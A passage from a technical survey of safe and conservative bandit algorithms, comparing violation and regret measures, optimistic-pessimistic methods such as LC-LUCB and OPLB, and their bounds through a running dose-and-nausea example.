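In the running example, λ* = 0.7/0.6 ≈ 1.17, the gain in relief per unit of permitted nausea computed earlier. For the alternating doctor, the right-hand side is 0 + (0.7/0.6) × 15 = 17.5, which equals the positive-part regret in the table. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ* is at most one divided by the safety gap, so a known safe action with a wide gap limits how much a learner can gain from violations.

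Pandit and colleagues use this argument to derive a bound on positive-part regret from bounds on signed regret and positive-part violation. A researcher who has signed regret and positive-part violation therefore doesn't need to report positive-part regret as well. Signed regret and aggregate violation are not enough to bound positive-part regret, since both are zero for the alternating doctor.

The argument fails when each action has to respect the limit. If τ were 0.69, the best single safe dose would still be A. A doctor who always prescribed B would exceed the limit by only 0.01 per patient but would earn 0.7 more reward per patient than the comparator. Over 100 patients, the violation would total 1 and the extra reward would total 70. When small violations can add this much reward, a small total violation is weak evidence that the learner earned its reward safely.

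### Saving up safety and spending it later

A learner scored by aggregate violation can play very safe actions and then use the accumulated credit to play dangerous ones. Gangrade and Saligrama call this "banking" and "spending" safety. Suppose the expected cost alternates between ε above the limit and ε below it. As Pandit and colleagues point out, the aggregate violation then never exceeds ε, while the positive-part violation grows to εT/2. Judged by aggregate violation alone, the learner would look almost perfectly safe, although it breaks the limit in half the rounds.

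Letting cautious rounds offset unsafe ones suits an advertising budget, because money saved one day can be spent the next. But as Gangrade and colleagues remark, giving one patient a placebo does not make up for treating another unsafely. Counting only the positive part of each round's violation prevents this offsetting, because a cautious round then leaves the total violation unchanged.

Another common safeguard is to check the running total after every round instead of only at the end. This prevents a learner from exceeding the limit early and making up for it later, but still lets it offset risky rounds with safer earlier ones. Suppose the total expected cost must never exceed 0.4 times the number of patients so far. A doctor who alternates between doses A and B, starting with A, has totals of 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.6 after the first four patients, and so stays within the limits of 0.4, 0.8,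 1.2 and 1.6. A doctor who starts with B exceeds the limit with the first patient. Under either schedule, half the patients receive a dose with a 70% risk of nausea.

Risks can also offset each other within a single round if the limit applies to an average over different kinds of patients. If half the patients are sensitive, a policy with a 60% risk for them and a 20% risk for everyone else has an average risk of 40%. Its violation would be zero in every round, even though it is unsafe for each sensitive patient. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan (2025), in *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, rule this out by requiring the expected cost to stay within the limit for every possible set of patient characteristics. Their comparator, the policy of a "clairvoyant" decision-maker, must meet the same requirement. Pandit and colleagues analyse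 both the average limit and the limit for every set of characteristics. An oracle that only has to meet the limit on average is the more demanding comparator, because it can take more risk with the patients who benefit most from it.

### What a limit on the mean leaves open

These scores all use expected costs rather than harm that has actually occurred. The learner never observes expected costs, and a researcher can usually compute them only in a simulation or a mathematical model.

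For the coin-tossing doctor, the expected number of nausea cases among 100 patients is 40, exactly at the limit. The actual number has a standard deviation of 4.9 and exceeds 40 about 46% of the time. The alternating doctor has the same expected number of cases but a smaller standard deviation, 3.9. Someone who cared only about the total number of sick patients would therefore slightly prefer the alternating doctor, even though that doctor has the worse score, a violation of 15.

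Chance has less effect on the overall rate of nausea in a long trial. With 10,000 patients, the share of nausea cases under the coin has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so a limit on the mean controls the overall rate quite well. The length of the trial makes no difference to an individual patient, who either becomes ill or does not.

### Which score suits which comparator

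Measures that work well for comparing a learner with the oracle can be useless with another comparator, because each comparator involves different assumptions about the learner's information and safety requirements.

| Comparator | Score for reward | Score for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Cumulative regret | Violation, or the probability of any violation |
| Best learnable policy | Avoidable error within a class of safe policies | Whether the learner belongs to the class |
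| Reachable optimum | Distance of the final recommendation from the optimum | Probability of any violation during the trials |
| Baseline policy | Ratio to the baseline's cumulative reward, together with regret | Whether the ratio ever falls below the required level |

Regret against the oracle should be considered together with constraint violation, for the reasons above. The best learnable policy is optimal only among policies that meet a particular safety rule, so comparing a learner with it makes sense only if the learner meets the same rule.

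For safe exploration, as in SafeOpt, the natural score is the difference in expected reward between the reachable optimum and the action the learner finally recommends. This difference is not summed over rounds, so two learners that recommend the same action get the same score, even if one needed a hundred trials and the other ten thousand. A fair comparison therefore also requires the number of trials.

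### Staying close to a baseline

Conservative bandits suit a company that already has a working policy and may care less about an absolute limit than about not doing much worse than before. In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) study a learner that minimises a cost. After every round, its total expected cost must be at most 1 + α times that of the existing policy, called the baseline. They assume that the company knows the baseline's expected costs from past data. When the learner maximises a reward instead, its total expected reward must stay above 1 − α times the baseline's.

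Pacchiano and colleagues noted in 2024 that this constraint, unlike the limit τ, depends on the history. An action that is too risky in one round may be acceptable in a later one, once the learner has built up a surplus.

The baseline constraint has no effect on an oracle that knows all the rewards, because the best action never earns less than the baseline and the oracle can play it from the first round. Ordinary regret and constrained regret are therefore equal. The constraint does affect the learner, because it restricts exploration.

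Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, describes the restriction as an account. If $b_s$ is the baseline action in round s and $a_s$ the learner's, the balance after round t must never be negative:

$$D_t=R_0+\sum_{s\le t}\big[\,r(a_s)-(1-\alpha)\,r(b_s)\,\big]\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The reserve $R_0$ is an opening balance that the learner is allowed to lose. Suppose the baseline is dose A with a reward of 0.2, and α is 0.05. Each patient on A adds 0.01 to the balance, while trying an untested drug could subtract 0.19 if the drug does not work at all. Without a reserve, the doctor has to treat 19 patients with A before trying the new drug. With a reserve of 0.19, the doctor could try it on the first patient. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, that every round must earn at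 least 1 − α times the baseline's reward. Under this rule, the doctor could not try the drug until other evidence showed that its reward was at least 0.19.

This kind of constraint protects only the quantity it measures. A doctor who prescribes B to everyone earns 4.5 times the reward of baseline A and so meets the requirement, but 70% of the patients feel sick. To protect patients from nausea, the doctor would have to apply the baseline constraint to the cost. Even then, as Chen and colleagues point out, a running total would let the doctor offset unsafe choices with earlier safe ones, as in the example of the alternating doses.

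Like the limits on cost, Cheng's requirement applies to expected rewards, not actual ones. *SHPRR* (2026) constrains actual rewards, which is harder, for a learner that wants to find the best action. In each round, the realised shortfall is the baseline's mean reward minus the reward received, and the sum of these shortfalls must never exceed a fixed budget. The sum therefore depends partly on luck. Suppose the baseline mean is 0.2, the budget is 1, and a doctor tests a drug exactly as good as the baseline. There is a 33% chance that none of the first five patients recover, which would use up the budget. Each recovery lowers the sum by 0.8, so a learner that found a good action could go on sampling forever. The model therefore also needs a separate cap on the number of trials.

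When the learner doesn't know the baseline's reward, how it compares two actions affects how often it can explore. Suppose an action is safe if its reward is at least 95% of the baseline's, and the learner knows only that the baseline's reward is between 0.4 and 0.6. If a new action is identical to the baseline, comparing its lowest possible reward with the baseline's highest gives 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.6 = −0.17, so the action looks unsafe. But the two rewards are the same number, so the difference between the new action's reward and 95% of the baseline's is 5% of that number, which is at least 0.02. Cheng therefore bounds this difference directly.

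In Cheng's simulations, each run had 20 past observations and 200 further rounds, with α = 0.05 and no reserve. When all past observations came from the baseline, a learner that bounded the two rewards separately fell back on the baseline in 94% of rounds and earned only 0.07% more than the baseline did. A learner that bounded the difference between the rewards and re-evaluated its earlier decisions as new data came in fell back in 12% of rounds and earned 1.9% more. An unconstrained learner earned 2.7% more but broke the constraint in 16.4% of runs.

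The two constrained learners never violated the constraint in 256 runs. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the probability of failure is below 1.16% in that setting. The safety guarantee comes from a proof that depends on the model's assumptions.

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, extend the baseline constraint to learners that never see a numerical reward. In each round, the learner shows a user two items, such as two search results, and observes only which one the user prefers. An item's score is its probability of beating the best available item, so it is at most ½. The safety ratio after t rounds is

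$$\rho_t=\frac{\text{total score of the better item in each pair}}{\text{total score of the baseline items}},$$

and it must stay at or above 1 − α. Because only the better item counts, any pair that includes the baseline item is safe. A learner that has run out of surplus can thus show the baseline next to an item it wants to learn about. Showing the baseline against itself would be just as safe but would reveal nothing. The regret, on the other hand, uses the average utility of both items, so a poor second item still increases it.

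The experiments compare each conservative learner with an unconstrained one and with a learner that always chooses the baseline. Each learner ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems. In one set of problems, an item's utility was a linear function of its features; in the other, it was one of 64 quadratic functions.

| | Required ratio | Mean safety ratio | Regret, relative to unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
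| Linear, unconstrained | 0.95 | falls to 0.839 | 1 |
| Linear, conservative | 0.95 | never below 0.991 | 1.39 |
| Linear, baseline only | 0.95 | 1 | about 4.9 |
| Quadratic, unconstrained | 0.98 | starts at 0.862 | 1 |
| Quadratic, conservative | 0.98 | never below 1.014 | 2.69 |
| Quadratic, baseline only | 0.98 | 1 | about 6.6 |

The unconstrained learners broke the constraint only in about the first 100 rounds of the linear problems and the first 190 of the quadratic ones. A ratio computed only at the end of the 10,000 rounds would not have shown these violations. The conservative learners avoided the early losses but had more regret than the unconstrained learners, though much less than the learner that never left the baseline. When the constraint was loose, with α at 0.05 or more or only ten items to choose from, the conservative learner in the quadratic problems did at least as well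 as the unconstrained one.

The safety results are weaker than they look because the ratios are averages over the 50 problems, which can hide violations. If 49 runs had a ratio of 1 and one had 0.8, the mean would be 0.996, well above the required 0.95. The share of runs with any violation, which Cheng reports, would be more informative. Deb and colleagues also tuned their algorithms for the experiments. In the linear problems, the conservative learner used margins of error only one-twentieth as wide as those in the safety proof, so the proof does not cover these runs. Deb and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their safety is purely empirical.

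## Learning with no violations

Many algorithms achieve hard enforcement, meaning that with high probability no round has a violation, by using pessimistic estimates of costs and optimistic estimates of rewards. They rule out every action that could be unsafe given the data so far, then pick the remaining action that could have the highest reward. Their regret against the oracle grows roughly as √T, the same rate as without a limit, but with an extra factor that depends on the safe action.

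### Optimistic-pessimistic algorithms

LC-LUCB (for "linear constraint linear UCB"), which Pacchiano and colleagues proposed in 2024, is for problems in which every action must respect the limit. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes least-squares estimates of $\theta^*$ and $\mu^*$ from the past rewards and costs, with a confidence set around each.
2. It computes the pessimistic cost of each action, which is the highest cost that any parameter in the cost confidence set gives it, and rules out all actions whose pessimistic cost is above τ.
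3. It computes the optimistic reward of each remaining action, which is the highest reward that any parameter in the reward confidence set gives it, and plays the action with the highest value.
4. It adds the observed reward and cost to the data.

The two extremes have simple formulas. For an action x, the margin of error in round t is $w_t(x)=\beta_t\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}x}$, which is small if the learner has often tried similar actions. The optimistic reward and the pessimistic cost are then

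$$\tilde r_t(x)=\langle x,\hat\theta_t\rangle+\alpha_r\,w_t(x),\qquad \tilde c_t(x)=\langle x,\hat\mu_t\rangle+w_t(x).$$

The number $\alpha_r\ge 1$ makes the confidence set for the reward wider than is statistically necessary, and the proof below shows why. The formula for the cost is slightly simplified. LC-LUCB assumes the learner knows the cost $c_0$ of the safe action $x_0$, so it only has to estimate $\mu^*$ in the directions perpendicular to $x_0$.

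With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence set contains $\mu^*$ in every round, in which case every action the algorithm plays is safe. The safe action always passes the second step, so the learner has an action to play in every round.

Suppose the doctor in the running example can also prescribe any dose between A and B, and that the response is linear. Dose p, the vector (1 − p, p), then has an expected reward of 0.2 + 0.7p and an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.6p. The oracle prescribes p = ½, which has a reward of 0.55 and a cost of 0.4. The doctor knows A's cost but not B's. At first, B might make every patient ill as far as the doctor knows, so the doctor can certify doses only up to p = ⅓, because ⅔ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 1 = 0.4. Patients on these doses provide information about B. Once the doctor estimates B's cost at 0.7 with a margin of 0.1, the pessimistic cost of B is 0.8 and the highest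 certified dose is p = 3/7 ≈ 0.43. As the margin shrinks, this dose approaches the oracle's.

In 2020, Pacchiano and colleagues introduced OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit), which does the same with mixtures of actions, for problems in which the limit applies to the policy as a whole. OPLB applies the two formulas to the mean action of each policy, rules out policies with a pessimistic cost above τ, and draws an action from the remaining policy with the highest optimistic reward. OPB, a variant for a finite list of unrelated actions, solves the oracle's linear program with upper confidence bounds in place of the true rewards and costs. Like the oracle, OPB never needs to mix more than two actions when there is one limit.

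### Why optimism fails under a limit

The proof that LC-LUCB has low regret starts by splitting the regret in two. If $x_t^*$ is the oracle's action and $x_t$ the learner's, then

$$\text{Regret}_\tau(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T\big[r(x_t^*)-\tilde r_t(x_t)\big]+\sum_{t=1}^T\big[\tilde r_t(x_t)-r(x_t)\big].$$

The second sum is the amount by which the learner overestimates the rewards of the actions it plays. It grows slowly, because playing an action reduces the margin of error for that action and similar ones. Over T rounds, the square roots in the margins add up to at most $\sqrt{2dT\log(1+TL^2/\lambda)}$, whatever actions the learner plays.

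Without a limit, the first sum is never positive. UCB plays the action with the highest optimistic reward, which is at least the optimistic reward of $x_t^*$ and therefore at least its true reward. This argument fails if the learner has ruled out $x_t^*$ as possibly unsafe. That happens easily because the oracle's action often has a cost of exactly τ, so even a small margin of error excludes it.

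In the example, suppose the doctor knows the reward of A and estimates the reward of B at 0.9, also with a margin of 0.1. If $\alpha_r=1$, the optimistic reward of the highest certified dose is 4/7 × 0.2 + 3/7 × 1.0 ≈ 0.543. This is less than the 0.55 that the oracle earns, so the doctor is not optimistic enough. If there were a third drug, known to be safe and to have a reward of 0.545, the doctor would prescribe it to everyone, learn nothing more about B, and lose 0.005 per patient forever.

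### Repairing the proof with the safe action

The repair is to compare the learner's choice with a mixture of the oracle's action and the safe action, instead of the oracle's action itself. Let γ be the largest weight for which the learner can certify

$$\tilde x_t=\gamma\,x_t^*+(1-\gamma)\,x_0 .$$

Write w for the margin of error at $x_t^*$. The true cost of $x_t^*$ is at most τ, the estimate can be too high by w, and pessimism adds another w, so the pessimistic cost is at most τ + 2w. Because the cost of the safe action is known, the pessimistic cost of the mixture is γ times that of $x_t^*$ plus (1 − γ)$c_0$. Setting this equal to τ gives

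$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\tau-c_0}{\tau-c_0+2w}.$$

Mixing in the safe action, whose reward is $r_0$, lowers the true reward by (1 − γ)(r($x_t^*$) − $r_0$). Widening the reward confidence set raises the optimistic reward of the mixture by at least γ($\alpha_r$ − 1)w. The mixture therefore looks at least as good as the oracle's action really is if

$$(\alpha_r-1)\,w\ \ge\ \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\big(r(x_t^*)-r_0\big).$$

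By the bound on γ, the fraction on the right is at most 2w/(τ − $c_0$), so w cancels. The learner does not know r($x_t^*$), but rewards are at most 1, so it is enough to choose

$$\alpha_r=1+\frac{2(1-r_0)}{\tau-c_0}.$$

The learner could have played the mixture, so its chosen action has an optimistic reward at least as high as the mixture's, and the first sum is again never positive. The cancellation works because rewards and costs come from the same trials. When uncertainty about costs forces the learner to stay further from the oracle's action, it is also unsure of the rewards, so the bonus for trying actions in that direction is larger.

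In the running example, $\alpha_r$ = 1 + 2 × 0.8/0.3 ≈ 6.3. With the margins above, the optimistic reward of the highest certified dose rises from 0.543 to 0.771, so the doctor would prefer that dose to the third drug and keep learning about B.

Only the second sum is left, which gives

$$\text{Regret}_\tau(T)\ \le\ (\alpha_r+1)\,\beta_T\sqrt{2dT\log\!\big(1+TL^2/\lambda\big)} .$$

The theorem in the paper has $\alpha_r$ where this formula has $\alpha_r+1$. The larger factor is the correct one, because the true and the optimistic parameter can lie on opposite sides of the estimate, and the paper's bound for OPLB includes it. The order of the bound is the same either way. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is

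$$\Big(1+\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\Big)\,d\sqrt T .$$

The mixture in this proof must be an available action, so the set of actions has to be star-convex around the safe action. OPLB doesn't need this condition, since a policy can always give some probability to the safe action. But its regret depends on the mean action of each policy, while its data come from the actions it draws. The difference averages out over time and adds another term of order √T to the bound.

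### How the choice of safe action affects regret

Learning is harder when the ratio of 1 − $r_0$ to τ − $c_0$ is large. One sentence in the 2024 paper says the opposite, but the bound clearly supports this reading. The numerator is the most the learner could lose per round by playing the safe action. The denominator, the safety gap, determines how much room the learner has to try uncertain actions.

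The 2020 paper used the factor 1 + 2/(τ − $c_0$), which does not depend on the safe action's reward. In the 2024 version, the factor is smaller when that reward is higher. The table compares three possible safe actions in the running example. The placebo and the established drug are additional options, and neither changes the oracle's reward of 0.55.

| Safe action | Reward | Cost | $\alpha_r$, 2020 | $\alpha_r$, 2024 | $\alpha_r$ if the oracle's reward were known |
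|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Placebo | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Established drug | 0.5 | 0.38 | 101 | 51 | 6 |

The established drug's reward is almost as high as the oracle's, but it is the worst of the three starting points because it leaves a safety gap of only 0.02. A hospital may therefore find it hard to improve on a treatment that already uses nearly all the permitted risk. The last column replaces 1 − $r_0$ with the oracle's true advantage over the safe action, which is sufficient for the proof. This change makes A a better starting point than the placebo, reversing their order under the 2024 formula.

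With several limits, $\alpha_r$ depends on the smallest safety gap. If A had a gap of 0.3 for nausea but only 0.05 for a limit on blood pressure, $\alpha_r$ would be 33.

A learner that knows an action is safe, but not its reward or cost, has to measure them first. Pacchiano and colleagues have the learner play the safe action until its margin of error is small compared with the safety gap and with 1 − $r_0$. In the running example, with 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, their analysis implies that this phase lasts for about 1,150 to 4,600 patients. A doctor who prescribes A to all of them loses 0.35 per patient against the policy-level oracle, or about 400 to 1,600 in total.

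These bounds guarantee little over realistic horizons. In the running example with 10,000 patients, the bound for OPB is roughly 30,000, while a doctor who always prescribed A would lose only 3,500. The bound falls below that doctor's loss only after around a million patients. OPB may do much better than its bound, which has to cover the worst case and uses loose constants.

### The price of not knowing the costs

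A high upper bound could simply be the result of a weak algorithm or a loose proof. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound. Write g for the safety gap τ − $c_0$. If T is large enough, then for every algorithm that keeps to the limit there is a problem in which its regret is at least as large as each of these two terms:

$$\frac{1}{8e^2}\cdot d\sqrt T\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{21}\cdot\frac{1-r_0}{g^2}.$$ The first term comes from ordinary linear bandits, and the second is due to the limit.

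When d = 10, T = 1,000,000, $r_0$ = 0.2 and the safety gap is 0.01, the ordinary term is about 169 and the safety term is about 381. The lower bound is the larger of the two, 381.

The proof of the safety term uses the pair of problems described earlier, which differ only in the cost of action 4. This cost is 2g above the limit in the first problem and g below it in the second. A learner that does well in the second problem has to discover that action 4 costs less than the limit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, telling apart two costs that differ by 3g takes at least about 1/(9g²) trials, or 1,100 for g = 0.01. In the first problem these trials are wasted, because action 2 has the same cost as action 4 and a higher reward. The learner loses 4(1 − $r_0$)/7 ≈ 0.46 on each trial and about 500 in total, which is more than enough for the bound of 381.

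Both problems have the same rewards, so even a learner that knew $\theta^*$ could not avoid this loss. The safety term therefore comes entirely from not knowing $\mu^*$. It is also learning loss, since every safe algorithm incurs it.

Over a million rounds, a regret of 381 is 0.0004 per round. The safety term doesn't grow with T, so the ordinary term overtakes it after about five million rounds. With a gap of 0.3, as in the running example, the safety term is about 0.4. This term becomes important if the gap is tiny compared with the length of the trial. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the bound grows in proportion to T, and Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that learning is impossible in the worst case. Even then, the theorem can't establish a large loss per round, because its condition on T limits the bound to (1 − $r_0$)/457 per round, or 0.0018 for $r_0$ = 0.2.

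The upper bound is far higher. With the same numbers, δ = 0.01, and all other constants equal to 1, LC-LUCB has $\alpha_r$ = 161 and a regret bound of about 39 million. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no learner can lose more than one million in a million rounds, and the bound is uninformative at that horizon. Always playing the safe action loses at most 0.8 per round, and the LC-LUCB bound improves on that only after more than five billion rounds.

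The safety gap also enters the two bounds differently. It multiplies the √T term in the upper bound, as if staying safe added regret throughout the trial, but in the lower bound it appears in a separate term that doesn't grow with T. The unavoidable regret from not knowing $\mu^*$ could be close to either bound. Gangrade and Saligrama note that a factor like the one in the upper bound appears in all known regret bounds for hard enforcement, and they interpret it as the added regret from always being safe. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the lower bound's dependence on the safety gap can be improved.

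### Nonlinear rewards and costs

Pacchiano and colleagues extend OPLB to rewards and costs that are not linear, as long as the true functions belong to known classes. The algorithm keeps all functions that fit the data well enough. Instead of widening the reward confidence set, it adds a bonus to the optimistic reward of each policy:

$$\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\times\big(\text{largest disagreement among the remaining cost functions about the policy's cost}\big).$$

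The bonus makes up for the reward the learner might lose by being pessimistic about that policy's cost. If the learner already knew the cost function, there would be no disagreement and no bonus.

The regret bound is therefore easier to interpret than in the linear case. Its main part has the order

$$\sqrt{d_r\,T}\;+\;\frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{d_c\,T},$$

apart from factors that depend on the sizes of the two classes and on logarithms. Here $d_r$ and $d_c$ are the eluder dimensions of the reward and cost classes. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action can still reveal something that the earlier ones did not determine. The first term is what the learner pays for not knowing the rewards and the second is what it pays for not knowing the costs. Only the second contains the safety gap. A simple cost function can thus keep the price of safety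 low even if the reward function is complicated.

This extension works only when the limit applies to the policy as a whole. If each action had to be safe, the learner might never be able to certify some safe actions. The optimisation problem in each round can also be intractable. The 2025 method of Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan also handles nonlinear rewards and costs. It fits both functions by offline regression, which is ordinary curve fitting on data already collected.

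### Exploring first

An older approach is to learn the safe region before trying to earn much reward. Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, first plays random actions from a small region that is safe for every parameter the learner considers possible. After T′ rounds it switches to the optimistic-pessimistic rule, without widening the confidence set. It keeps learning in this second phase, unlike a pure explore-then-commit algorithm.

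The exploration phase serves the same purpose as the wider confidence set in LC-LUCB. Its regret is proportional to its length, T′. Afterwards, the learner's estimate of the safe region's boundary is off by about 1/√T′, so the remaining rounds add about T/√T′ regret. The total is smallest when T′ is about T^(2/3), and it is then also of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

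Amani and colleagues prove a rate of √T if the oracle's action satisfies the limit with a positive margin and the learner knows a lower bound on that margin. They call the margin the "safety gap", although it is measured at the oracle's action, not the safe action. The learner can then certify the oracle's action after an exploration phase whose length grows only with the logarithm of T. In their model, however, the set of actions is convex and the objective is linear, so the oracle's action has a positive margin only if the limit doesn't reduce the oracle's reward. When it does, the guarantee is T^(2/3).

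If the learner doesn't know the difference, a modified version of the algorithm estimates it during exploration and stops exploring as soon as the estimate allows. This version has no regret analysis, but it performed better than the cautious choice of T′ in a simulation where the difference was positive.

Comparing Safe-LUCB with LC-LUCB isn't entirely fair, because Safe-LUCB solves a different problem, one without a separate cost signal. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that their √T rate applies to that problem only in special cases.

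### Faster computation

The optimistic action can also be hard to compute, because the optimistic reward is a convex function of the action, and maximising a convex function over a general set can be NP-hard. LC-LUCB avoids this if the actions form finitely many line segments that start at the safe action. On each segment, a line search finds the last point that the learner can certify as safe. A convex function on a segment is highest at one of the ends, so the algorithm only has to compare these points and the safe action.

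For OPLB, Afsharrad and colleagues replace the rounded confidence set for the reward with a larger one that has flat sides and 2d corners. The best parameter is always at a corner, so the algorithm can solve one convex problem for each corner and keep the best solution. The larger set multiplies the regret bound by √d.

They also propose a shortcut that can solve the original problem exactly. The safety constraint requires the margin of error to be at most τ minus the estimated cost. Replacing the margin in the optimistic reward with this upper limit gives a linear function that is never lower than the optimistic reward of any certified policy. The algorithm maximises this linear function. If the margin equals the limit at the solution, the two functions are equal there, so the solution is also optimal for the original problem. Otherwise, the algorithm solves the 2d convex problems instead.

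Thompson sampling replaces the search for the most favourable parameter with a random draw. Safe-LTS, which Moradipari and colleagues introduced in 2019, draws a reward parameter around the estimate and plays the best certified action for that parameter. It still uses a confidence set to decide which actions are safe, and the resulting curved constraints slow the computation.

S-COLTS, one of three algorithms that Gangrade and Saligrama proposed in 2025, draws the cost parameter at random as well. In each round it draws a single random vector $\zeta_t$ and computes

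$$\tilde\theta_t=\hat\theta_t+\beta_t\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\zeta_t,\qquad \tilde\mu_t=\hat\mu_t-\beta_t\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}\zeta_t .$$

It then finds the action that would be best if these were the true parameters. If the set of actions has flat sides, this is a linear program. The resulting action may be unsafe, because the draw can make an action look safer than it is. The algorithm therefore moves from this action towards the safe action until it reaches a point that is safe for all parameters in the confidence set, and plays that point. In the dose example with a certified maximum of p = 0.43, a doctor whose draw suggested p = 0.6 would prescribe 0.43.

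Because the two formulas have opposite signs, a draw that makes the oracle's action look more rewarding also makes it appear to use less of each limit. With a constant probability, the action therefore remains feasible in the drawn problem and looks at least as good as it really is. With separate random draws for the reward and for each of m limits, every limit would have its own chance of excluding the oracle's action. If each binding limit excluded it half the time, the action would remain feasible under ten such limits in only about one draw in a thousand. Gangrade and Saligrama report that separate draws became less effective in simple experiments as the number of limits grew.

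To compare the algorithms, let h be 1 plus the oracle's advantage over the safe action divided by the safety gap. According to Gangrade and Saligrama, the regret bounds and the computation compare as follows, apart from logarithmic factors:

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Main computation per round |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic-pessimistic, exact | h · d√T | NP-hard in general |
| Optimistic-pessimistic, relaxed | h · d^(3/2)√T | several problems with curved constraints |
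| Safe-LTS | h · d^(3/2)√T | one problem with curved constraints |
| S-COLTS | h · d^(3/2)√T | one problem with linear constraints |

All four methods have zero violation with high probability. Faster computation increases the bound by a factor of √d, or about 3.2 in ten dimensions. S-COLTS doesn't need the safe action's cost in advance, because it starts by playing that action until it has a good estimate of the safety gap. It also doesn't need $\alpha_r$, and its bound uses the oracle's true advantage over the safe action instead of the conservative 1 − $r_0$.

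### What simulations add

A researcher can plot regret in a simulation only because they chose $\theta^*$ and $\mu^*$ and can therefore compute the oracle's reward.

Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS in 3, 5 and 10 dimensions, at thresholds τ of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The actions lay on line segments from the zero vector, which was the safe action, to shifted copies of a single vector. Each curve averaged 10 runs. LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS in every case and kept its cost within the limit. At τ = 0.8 the limit was not binding, because an unconstrained optimum had a cost below 0.561. LC-LUCB's advantage at that threshold therefore can't come from finding a better policy at the edge of the safe region.

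In a second test, the actions filled the unit ball in 5 or 10 dimensions, and the researchers drew the parameters and the threshold at random for each of 10 runs. To make LC-LUCB computable, they replaced the ball with line segments from the centre to randomly chosen points. LC-LUCB again had lower regret. Ten runs is a small sample for problems that vary this much, but the result agrees with LC-LUCB's regret bound, which has the better dependence on the dimension d.

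Pacchiano and colleagues also conclude from the first test that learning gets harder as τ falls. But changing τ can also change the oracle's reward, so regrets at different thresholds are not directly comparable. Their test of OPB on the four-action problem described earlier avoids this difficulty, because the oracle's reward is the same at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.8. Regret still rose as τ fell. Part of the increase may be due to OPB's own caution, because its $\alpha_r$ rises from 3.25 at τ = 0.8 to 10 at τ = 0.2.

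Afsharrad and colleagues compared their two convex versions of OPLB on the unit-disk problem described earlier, in which the oracle earns 3 per round. They did 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds each. The version with the shortcut had only slightly lower regret on average. In most runs the two performed about equally well, but in a smaller group the shortcut reduced regret substantially. In one such run, the learner with the shortcut approached the oracle's policy while the other stayed further from it. An average over 10 runs could easily have hidden this pattern.

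The regret guarantee doesn't apply to these runs, because it assumes rewards between 0 and 1. With a safe action at the centre of the disk, the algorithm's formula gives $\alpha_r$ = 1 + 2/0.5 = 5. The oracle's advantage over that action is 3, so the proof would need $\alpha_r$ = 1 + 2 × 3/0.5 = 13. The safety guarantee still applies, because it depends only on the confidence set for the costs.

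## Learning with small violations

Hard enforcement requires a known safe action, and its regret bound grows as the safety gap shrinks. Soft enforcement only requires total violation to grow more slowly than T, so the learner can test actions that may be unsafe. This avoids both drawbacks, and regret can be far lower.

### Trying actions that might be safe

The usual method is doubly optimistic play, in which the learner is optimistic about both costs and rewards. In 2022, Chen and colleagues proposed DOSLB, which applies this method to linear bandits. Gangrade and colleagues call it DOSS (doubly-optimistic safe selection) in the 2024 version of the paper. In each round, the learner keeps every action whose cost is at most τ under at least one parameter in the confidence set for $\mu^*$, then plays the one with the highest optimistic reward. LC-LUCB, by contrast, keeps only actions that are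 safe under every parameter in the set.

Suppose again that the doctor can prescribe any dose p between A (p = 0) and B (p = 1). At first, B might make nobody ill as far as the doctor knows, so the optimistic doctor gives the first patient B, with a 0.7 chance of nausea. Later, the doctor estimates B's cost at 0.7 with a margin of 0.1. The highest dose each doctor would then prescribe is:

| | Dose p | Expected reward | Expected cost |
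|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic about costs | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Oracle | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Optimistic about costs | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

As the margin shrinks, the pessimistic doctor's dose approaches the oracle's from below and the optimistic doctor's approaches it from above. The pessimistic doctor's underdosing counts as regret, and the optimistic doctor's overdosing counts as constraint violation.

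The method needs no safe action because the oracle's action x* stays among the candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence set contains $\mu^*$, and under $\mu^*$ the cost of x* is at most τ. The learner's action $x_t$ therefore has an optimistic reward at least as high as the true reward of x*. Write $u_t=2w_t(x_t)$ for twice the margin of error at the learner's action. The optimistic reward can be too high by at most $u_t$ and the optimistic cost too low by at most $u_t$, so

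$$r(x^*)-r(x_t)\le u_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad c(x_t)-\tau\le u_t .$$

The $u_t$ sum to order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the learner plays. Regret and violation are therefore both at most of this order, and neither bound depends on the safety gap.

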